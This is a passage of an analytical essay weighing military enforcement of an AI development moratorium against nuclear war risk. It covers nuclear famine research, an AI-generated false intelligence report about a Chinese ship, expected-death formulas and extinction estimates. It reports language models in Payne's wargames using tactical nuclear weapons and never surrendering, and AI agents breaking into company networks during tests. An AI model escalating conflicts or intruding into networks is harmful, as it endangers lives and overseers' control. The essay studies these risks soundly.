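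Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping an American first strike credible. But scientists who favour disarmament have an interest in finding severe cooling, and neither interest is evidence about how high smoke would rise.

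The National Academies did not choose between the two groups. Their committee did no modelling of its own and found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine. It wanted American agencies to organise comparisons of different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel will publish its assessment in 2027, according to the UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

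Until then, a government considering a strike has to allow for both possibilities. If little soot reached the stratosphere, a war between the United States and Russia or China might kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, plus those who starved when trade broke down. If a lot did, several billion might die.

### Whether people could avoid the famine

Xia's team left out many ways people might feed themselves, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses or growing mushrooms and seaweed. According to Jehn, Rivers and colleagues (2024) later found that rapid changes of this kind, together with continued trade, could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide a balanced diet even after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere.

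Preventing mass starvation would be physically possible, but it would take extraordinary cooperation among governments that had just seen a nuclear war, some of which would barely exist. Countries restricted exports over a far smaller problem during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. Jehn, who wrote with help from a group that promotes emergency foods, accepts that nobody has worked out how to keep trade going.

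Other research suggests the outlook is worse. Xia's team did not count the loss of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn cites an estimate that losing such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 percent, with part of that loss adding to the loss from cold. Deep frost could also disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

Increased ultraviolet light would kill far fewer people than hunger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that damage to the ozone layer after a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. After the largest war, soot would block so much sunlight that skin cancer would kill fewer people than usual.

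People would probably be safest on islands in the Southern Hemisphere. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations in 2023 and thought Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most likely to cope. Australia does well in Xia's model because its wheat harvest holds up. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand could feed itself without trade by growing crops such as wheat and carrots. But New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, and without diesel its farmers would struggle to harvest the crops or get them to the cities.

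### Whether humanity would survive

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a nuclear war leaving survivors, and it very probably would. Even in the largest war Xia models, which leaves four-fifths of the people in the model without food, about 1.4 billion still have enough to eat after two years, more than the world's population in 1800. More people might die later, since harvests are worst in the third and fourth years, but the survivors would live in many countries, including some that no bomb had hit.

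Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on a 2007 study of nuclear winter, put the chance that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species* also considers it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly. There aren't enough warheads to destroy every city, and the areas where fallout would quickly kill people are fairly small.

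Civilisation could also collapse and never recover, even if some people survived. The chance of this is harder to estimate, because nobody has seen an industrial society rebuild without outside help. Survivors would have books and tools, and many would have useful skills, but they might lack fuel and spare parts, and a pandemic or another war could strike while they were weak. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how humanity might recover from a collapse, thinks humanity would be fairly likely to survive even if 99.9 percent of people died. That would leave about 8 million people, who might still not be able to rebuild.

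The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction or a permanent collapse within the next century at about 0.1 percent. Other published estimates, some of which cover only extinction, range from 0.005 to 1 percent. These figures account for the chance that no war happens, so the risk given a war is higher. If the chance of a war were one in three, Ord's estimate would imply a risk of about 0.3 percent once a war began. All of these estimates are educated guesses, and the true risk could lie well outside the range.

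### What a war would do to AI development

A nuclear war would stop AI development only if it did enormous damage. A few nuclear explosions, or a war between India and Pakistan, would leave most American and Chinese data centres standing. The US and China might then fear each other more and put even more effort into military AI. A small war could therefore kill millions of people without delaying superintelligence.

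A full exchange between the United States and Russia or China would probably halt the training of the most advanced models for years. Data centres need constant electricity, and a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country can damage power grids and electronics over hundreds of kilometres. Even countries that were not bombed could lose their suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. At Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers warned that the disruption would spread through the world's fragile supply chains.

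We can only guess how long the halt would last. Scientific papers, some engineers, and copies of trained models on drives around the world would survive. If the survivors had working chips and electricity, existing AI could help them rebuild. But a modern chip factory needs specialised equipment and materials from many countries, and hungry people would need fertiliser and medicine first. After the largest war, the halt seems more likely to last decades than a few years.

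Safety researchers would have little to work with during a delay that long, even if it gave them the time Yudkowsky thinks they need. Without large computers, they could do theoretical work but couldn't test it on advanced models. Many of today's safety researchers also live in or near San Francisco and London, which could well be targets.

The survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology and more willing to cooperate. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War, but within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union were in a nuclear arms race. If the war had started over a ban on AI, some survivors would blame AI and others the ban. They would also be short of workers, which would give them a strong reason to build machines to do the missing workers' jobs.

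A new moratorium might also be harder to enforce. MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China acting together, but a war between them might leave neither able to inspect a data centre in another country, let alone destroy it.

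## The risk of nuclear war if AI development continues

Nuclear war could happen even if no one attacked a holdout's data centre, because nine countries would still have nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 1 percent.

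Continued AI development could raise the risk of nuclear war. AI might give leaders false information in a crisis, or make a government fear that it could no longer retaliate after an attack. A government might also go to war because it expected a rival to build superintelligence first. If a moratorium prevented some of these wars, that would be a reason to enforce it.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident with the Chinese ship for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The incident happened in the spring, during the American war with Iran. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

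The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The standard format may have mattered as much as the original mistake, because the officers who read it had no obvious reason to treat it differently from other reports.

Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air (Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*). Officials didn't examine the report closely until shortly before the operation was due to start, and then they called it off. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

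The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It didn't answer CNN, but an official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also want an inquiry into a strike on Minab, in Iran, for which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated maps. Until investigators publish their findings, the account of the ship depends on anonymous sources.

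One of those sources said the report "almost started a war". American forces seem to have come close to boarding the ship, but a boarding is several steps away from a nuclear war. American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when it wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

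However, China consented to the *Yinhe* search, whereas armed Americans boarding a ship by force during a war might have met resistance. Suppose such a boarding had a 1 in 10 chance of causing deaths, those deaths had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to war with China, and that war had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming nuclear. The boarding would then carry a 1 in 2,000 risk of nuclear war. These odds are guesses, but they show why a near miss can be alarming yet very unlikely to end in catastrophe. A hundred such boardings would carry a risk of about 5 percent.

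Even a full nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, so Biddle goes too far in writing that the incident could have led to the extinction of humanity. But he is right that this danger exists even without superintelligence.

### Bad information in a nuclear crisis

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, extend that point to decisions about nuclear weapons. They argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could worsen leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation.

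Leaders would have very little time to notice an error. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire back. No one else has to approve the order. If an AI system summarised thousands of radar readings and intercepted messages on one page, the president's advisers could hardly check the page against its sources before the missiles landed.

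The summary might also repeat what the president already believed. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". A president who suspected that China was bluffing might ask for signs of a bluff and get a persuasive list of them. A human adviser can flatter a president too, but a good one may object to the question.

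Nuclear crises are also rare, so engineers have little crisis data for training a warning system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A machine could not have learned that from years of ordinary satellite readings.

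Others think these fears are exaggerated. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or broke into it (Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026)). Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, also doesn't expect AI to start a nuclear war soon (*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*).

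That is reassuring about the risk of machines launching missiles by themselves. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests that the other nuclear powers could make the same promise. But people were in charge at every stage in the case of the Chinese ship, and safeguards on the missiles don't correct a false report that reaches the person allowed to fire them.

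Better AI could also make some mistakes less likely. A second system might have found the chatbot's error within seconds by checking its conclusion against the manifest. Whether AI adds to the danger here depends a good deal on how armed forces check its work. Officials told CNN that the American government has no single standard for these checks.

### Language models in nuclear wargames

Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, published an experiment in early 2026 in which language models acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from those intentions. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

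At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened in three games, and a model chose it in only one of them.

The other two came from a rule that Payne had added to imitate accidents. Sometimes the game carried out a more aggressive action than the model had picked, and the opponent saw only the action carried out. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, and happened only once a game had reached the nuclear part of the scale. A fairer rule would sometimes have made an attack weaker than intended, as when a real missile fails to launch. The objection undermines the results on all-out war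 more than the 95 percent figure, because the models chose to use tactical weapons in many games without any accident.

Still, we can't infer from that figure how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The models had only the information provided in the game, no real lives were at stake, and Payne didn't have people play the same games for comparison. All three models are also much less capable than the best ones of December 2026.

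In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same roles. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but often differed over particular actions. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict an enemy's reaction could therefore fail to account for the character of the enemy's leader.

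### Whether AI could prevent a country from retaliating

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could be used to retaliate. Countries protect these weapons by hiding them in submarines and on mobile missile launchers. If AI could find all of a rival's weapons, a country might be able to destroy them without suffering retaliation.

The rival might then become dangerous before anyone attacked it. Edward Geist of RAND described this problem in 2018. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), an AI system that combined drone video, satellite data and social media posts could convince a government that it was about to lose its weapons. The government might build more missiles, keep them ready to launch immediately, or let local commanders launch them if they lost contact with the capital. These precautions would make an accidental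 war more likely, even if the AI system worked badly.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating hidden weapons, disabling the command systems that control them, or improving missile defences enough to stop any surviving missiles. They took each possibility seriously but concluded that deterrence would probably survive.

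To disarm a nuclear-armed country in a first strike, an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying each launcher. Suppose the country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 36 percent. At 99 percent per launcher it rises to 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one missile survives and could hit a city.

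Even if the attacker finds a launcher, the launcher can move while the attacker's missile is in the air. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track the launcher throughout the missile's flight and steer the missile towards it. The defender can make this harder with tunnels, decoys and jamming, and can use AI to plan them.

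Submarines are harder still to find, since radio waves and light hardly penetrate seawater and other noises in the sea can mask a submarine's sound. But their safety also depends on how many are at sea. The United States usually has several missile submarines on patrol, while Britain often has only one, so an enemy who could follow it would have located Britain's entire force.

The reassurance now looks weakest on hacking. Command systems have backups and are largely separate from the internet, and an attacker could never be sure of having blocked every route for a launch order. Since Winter-Levy and Lalwani wrote, however, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' networks during tests. Those networks were far easier targets than a nuclear command system, but a government can't easily know how much better a rival's secret models are. A superintelligence might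 also overcome obstacles that defeat any system built so far, so a government might not want to wait to find out.

### Attacking before a rival gets superintelligence

Countries have long gone to war because they expected to be weaker later. In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished modernising its army. A government would have a stronger motive to fight early if it believed superintelligence would give its rival permanent control of the world.

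The strength of that motive would depend on how bad the government thinks domination is compared with nuclear war. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will soon dominate them, and that bombing American data centres would cut it to 20 percent. If they regard domination as half as bad as a nuclear war, attacking makes sense to them as long as it has less than a 20 percent chance of causing one. If they regard domination as only a tenth as bad, that limit falls to 4 percent.

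These numbers leave out the danger Arnold described, of each side attacking early because it expects the other to. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list instability during the race as one of the five main problems that artificial general intelligence would create for national security.

Other RAND researchers think war is unlikely (Zachary Burdette and colleagues, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, 2025). Before attacking a rival to stop its AI development, leaders would have to believe that the rival was about to succeed, that its lead would be decisive and lasting, and that an attack would prevent it. Doubt about any of these is a reason to wait, and so is fear of retaliation. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, though some people urged it to.

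In the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, used a computer program to compare Soviet power with American power, according to a declassified American review. The program set the United States at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously weak, and by 1984 the Soviet score was 45. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were looking for signs of a surprise attack. When NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in November 1983, Soviet forces put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

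The Soviet leaders didn't attack, which supports Burdette's view that fear of falling behind seldom leads to war on its own. But they could still retaliate, and they had years to catch up. A government that expected its rival's AI to take off within months might believe it had neither advantage. It might also be mistaken, and go to war over a lead that did not exist. Perry World House's warning that deepfakes could mislead analysts applies here too.

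### How much of the risk a moratorium would remove

A moratorium would do little to prevent another mistake like the one about the Chinese ship. MIRI's treaty would ban new training runs above a certain size, but armed forces could keep using the chatbots they already had. The treaty might help indirectly by easing the fear of falling behind China, which is partly why the Pentagon is adopting AI quickly (Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). Requiring analysts to check AI-written reports before anyone acts on them would address the problem far more directly, and would not require a treaty.

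The hunt for submarines and launchers would probably also continue under a moratorium. Programs that search satellite images or sonar recordings can be much smaller than leading language models, so many would stay within MIRI's limits. But a moratorium would prevent a jump to systems good enough to overcome the defender's countermeasures.

A ban would help most with the fear of a rival's superintelligence. If the United States and China both stopped and could each verify that the other had, neither would have to worry about losing a race within months. But if one suspected the other of cheating, the fear would return, and the suspected country might be ahead because everyone else had stopped.

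Campaigners who want a pause without military threats can therefore claim that it would lower the risk of nuclear war even if superintelligence turned out to be harmless. Their opponents need to explain how a continued race would avoid these dangers, or why its benefits would justify them. Under MAIM, states would still fear a rival's lead, and supporters would try to limit their response to restrained sabotage, so the plan would reduce this risk less than a working moratorium would.

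People who would enforce the moratorium by force have to subtract the risk they create from the risk the moratorium removes. If the experts' 5 percent estimate is right and a moratorium would remove a fifth of that risk, it would lower the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war by one percentage point. A policy of threatening strikes that carried a 1 percent risk of such a war would cancel that benefit, and a single strike with a 10 percent risk would add ten times as much risk as the moratorium removed.

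If the AI race would otherwise raise the risk of nuclear war from 5 percent to 20 percent, a moratorium that prevented the increase would avoid 15 percentage points of risk, more than that strike would add. And if MIRI is right that a frightened government might bomb the holdout even without a treaty, enforcement would be responsible only for the risk it adds beyond that. Both arguments require the moratorium to hold after the strike, because a holdout that rebuilt its data centre would bring back the risk from the race.

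## Comparing the expected deaths

To choose between bombing a holdout's data centre and leaving it alone, a government could estimate how many people each choice would kill on average. The simplest version of this calculation needs five numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the AI project, left alone, kills everyone.
- *s* is the share of that chance that a strike removes.
- *e* is the chance of nuclear war that the strike adds.
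- *N* is the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion.
- *W* is the number of people who would die in the war. The examples below mostly use 5 billion, close to the worst case in research on nuclear famine.

A strike lowers the chance of extinction by p × s, so on average it prevents p × s × N deaths. On average it also causes e × W deaths. If the government counts only people alive today, and ignores overlaps and smaller losses such as the workers killed in the raid, the strike saves lives on average when

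p × s × N > e × W

Dividing by W gives the break-even war risk, the added chance of nuclear war at which the two sides are equal:

break-even war risk = (p × s × N) ÷ W

These are averages over many imagined cases. A real government would choose once, and afterwards billions of people would either be dead or not.

### Three cases

| Case | p | s | Deaths prevented on average | Break-even war risk |
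|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strike halves a moderate danger | 10% | 50% | 410 million | about 8% |
| Others soon build the same thing | 10% | 10% | 82 million | about 1.6% |
| A strike halves a near-certain danger | 95% | 50% | 3.9 billion | about 78% |

These inputs are illustrative. Past attacks on weapons programmes offer only rough evidence about s and e, and nobody can measure p.

The first two cases differ only in how much the strike reduces the risk from AI. Someone could think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still reject a strike with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, because they expect another country or company to finish the same work soon. The third case is close to Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and in that case almost any strike would reduce expected deaths.

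The formula counts some people twice, because a war causes no extra deaths if the AI later kills everyone anyway. If the two disasters are independent, correcting for this raises the first threshold from 8.2 to 8.6 percent. In the third case, the correction raises the threshold above 100 percent, so the strike would save lives on average even if it were certain to start the war. This is how Yudkowsky could defend bombing a Russian data centre when retaliation was certain.

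### Repeated strikes, threats and smaller wars

If a strike only delays the project, the members may have to strike again. Suppose each strike independently adds a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. Twenty strikes would then carry a risk of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With a threshold of 8 percent, each strike looks acceptable alone, but the combined risk far exceeds the threshold. Even if the twenty strikes removed all of a 10 percent danger, the break-even war risk would be only about 16 percent. The risks may not be independent, since a holdout that tolerated the first raid might tolerate the second, or might lose patience.

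A threat to strike can pass the test even if the strike itself would not. Suppose the holdout gives in 80 percent of the time, and inspections then remove 90 percent of the danger. The other 20 percent of the time, the members carry out a strike that removes half the danger and has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. On average, the policy removes 82 percent of the danger and adds a 2 percent risk of war. With p at 10 percent, the policy passes because the break-even risk is about 13 percent, well above 2 percent.

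The strike itself carries a 10 percent risk, which is above the 8 percent threshold, so a holdout that did the same calculation would have good reason to call the members' bluff.

Ending the AI race would also remove some risk of war, which lowers e. If a strike carried a 10 percent risk of war but ending the race removed 1.5 percentage points, the net increase would be 8.5 points, still just above the threshold in the first case.

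The size of the war can matter more than any of this. If it killed 500 million people instead of 5 billion, the break-even risk in the first case would rise from 8 to 82 percent. A government doesn't know in advance how large the war would be, so it has to average over the possibilities. Suppose that once anyone uses a nuclear weapon, there is a 20 percent chance of 5 billion deaths, a 30 percent chance of 500 million and a 50 percent chance of 10 million. The average is about 1.2 billion deaths, and the break-even risk is about 35 percent. The worst war accounts for 1 billion of those 1.2 billion deaths, so the answer depends mostly on how sure the government is that it could stop the fighting early.

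### Estimates of the risk from AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 of them gave answers with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

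AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, compared with 4 percent for a larger rival survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI might still have been more willing to answer. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

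A newer panel gave lower figures for a different disaster, in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert expects a 2 percent chance of this disaster by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10 percent.

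A disaster that killed only 10 percent of people would leave more than 7 billion alive. If that were the only possible disaster, a 10 percent chance of it would mean 82 million deaths on average, and a strike that halved that chance would break even at a war risk of about 0.8 percent. Some of the worse disasters the panel considered would kill many more people, so the true break-even risk would be higher, but how much higher can't be calculated from the median.

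People at AI companies often give higher numbers. Hubinger puts the chance that all humans die within the next decade at over 10 percent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, told the BBC that 10 percent in a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

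Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which is broader than extinction. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of AI turning out "catastrophic" at 20 percent.

Others are far more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, at over 80 percent, Yudkowsky at over 95 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Kraus recalls Yudkowsky telling a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

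Some critics reject such numbers altogether. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that no data support them and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, made a more specific objection. He thinks an AI that designed a deadly virus would still struggle to make it, because assembling it requires the right ingredients, order, temperature and surroundings. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

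Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt one route to extinction, but a superintelligence might use another route or be better at biology than drug companies are. Khlaaf and Shendruk are right that the percentages aren't based on measurements. But a government still has to decide whether to bomb, even if it refuses to give a number, and either way it acts as if p were above or below some level.

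### Why a government can't average them

Even for a single survey question, the break-even war risk depends on which average is used. With s at 50 percent, it is about 4 percent using the researchers' median answer of 5 percent, and about 13 percent using their mean of 16.2 percent. A strike with a 10 percent risk of nuclear war would therefore reduce expected deaths if the mean is used, but increase them if the median is used. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A government that trusted every respondent equally would have reason to use the mean, but then a few people with extreme views could decide whether it went to war.

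The estimate depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the same question, worded slightly differently, to people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are better evidence of who comes to such events than of the risk from AI.

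Small changes of wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every *job*. The forecast dates for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, a gap of 69 years, although the two achievements are almost the same.

Numbers also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but a summary above the L.A. Times article changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk treated it as a forecast for 2030. That makes the claim much more alarming, because it puts a 10 percent chance within three or four years instead of ten.

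Collecting more opinions doesn't help if they were copied from one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A government that asked several chatbots for p might therefore mistake one repeated opinion for a consensus.

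Discussion doesn't reliably settle the disagreement either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament in which experts on various dangers talked with forecasters who had excellent records, and both could win money for accuracy. The organisers hoped the two groups' estimates would converge, but on most dangers they didn't. On AI, according to Kauk, the estimates differed roughly tenfold. The best forecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or years, and that skill may not carry over to something unprecedented. The experts know more about AI, but may have entered the field because they were already worried.

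Finally, the surveys measure something different from the p in the formula. They cover AI in general, whereas p is the danger from one project, and they often include disempowerment, which people might survive. Both differences make the survey figures too high as estimates of p. But p is also the danger if nobody stops the project, and respondents may expect governments to step in before the worst happens. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected early disasters to prompt protective laws, which makes their figures too low.

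A government can instead calculate how large p would have to be for a strike to reduce expected deaths. If a strike would remove half the danger and add a 10 percent risk of a war that killed 5 billion people, p would have to exceed about 12 percent. Well-informed people disagree about whether it does. If the strike would remove only a tenth of the danger, p would have to exceed 61 percent, and only the most pessimistic people think it is that high.

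### Deaths that advanced AI might prevent

A successful strike could also cause deaths by delaying useful AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the danger from AI, makes a case for moving fairly quickly. He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

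Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. He also assumes that a superintelligence which worked as intended could stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

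(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That model only compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance.

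Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, people should then wait until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. At that point, another year of waiting would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. The wait would be about 15 years if the risk started at 95 percent and about nine years if it started at 50 percent. If it started at 10 percent, there would be no wait.

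The formula gives stranger results when safety research is slower. If the risk started at 95 percent and fell by only 2 percent of its value each year, the best delay would be about 28 years, close to the 30 years or more that Yudkowsky thinks safety research may need. Launching the AI then would still have a 54 percent chance of killing everyone. This delay is still the best under the formula because most people alive today would soon die of other causes anyway.

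This simple model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year among 8.2 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, because most people alive are still young. With the real death rate, and risk again falling by a tenth a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 6 percent, rather than 19.

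Bostrom's more elaborate models give distant years less weight, allow for a better quality of life after superintelligence and assume people are more cautious about gambling with the years they have. In most of them, the best delay is still no more than a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that none of this is an endorsement of a particular policy.

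### Adding the cost of delay to the formula

Suppose a strike delays superintelligence by five years, during which about 310 million people would die. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of working as intended, and would then have saved all of them, the delay causes 279 million deaths on average. Counting these deaths cuts the strike's benefit in the table's first case from 410 million lives to 131 million, and the break-even war risk from 8 percent to 2.6 percent. In the second case, the strike causes more deaths than it prevents even if there is no war. The third case hardly changes, because someone who thinks the AI will almost certainly kill everyone expects little good from it.

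The assumption that AI would save everyone from the first day is very generous. Bostrom notes that new medicines need long trials and time to reach people around the world. If AI prevented only a fifth of deaths in those five years, the break-even war risk in the first case would be about 7 percent. The delay could also be much longer than five years. Bostrom warns that a strictly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere.

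Most of Bostrom's critics attack his assumptions about what people want. On the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting years of life leaves out both. Bostrom answered that many people also want their parents to live, which favours developing superintelligence sooner. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue mattered, but thought it belonged in a separate analysis. He also said he considers the person-affecting view only a part of ethics, though one worth studying by itself.

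Other commenters pointed out two omissions that affect the numbers more directly. One was that some outcomes could be worse than death. For example, the powerful could control the AI and use it to keep everyone else in servitude, which would make a failed launch worse than Bostrom allows. Another commenter thought ordinary medical research might defeat ageing without superintelligence, and objected that Bostrom gave this no probability. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the kind of acceleration Bostrom argues for "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

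The paper helps explain why some leaders might refuse a ban, whatever its merits as ethics. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, had already warned that selfish people who value their own survival might accept more risk than is good for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any leader who understands superintelligence to want a ban, but an old leader who hoped to live for centuries more could understand the danger and still want to take the risk.

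### Counting future generations

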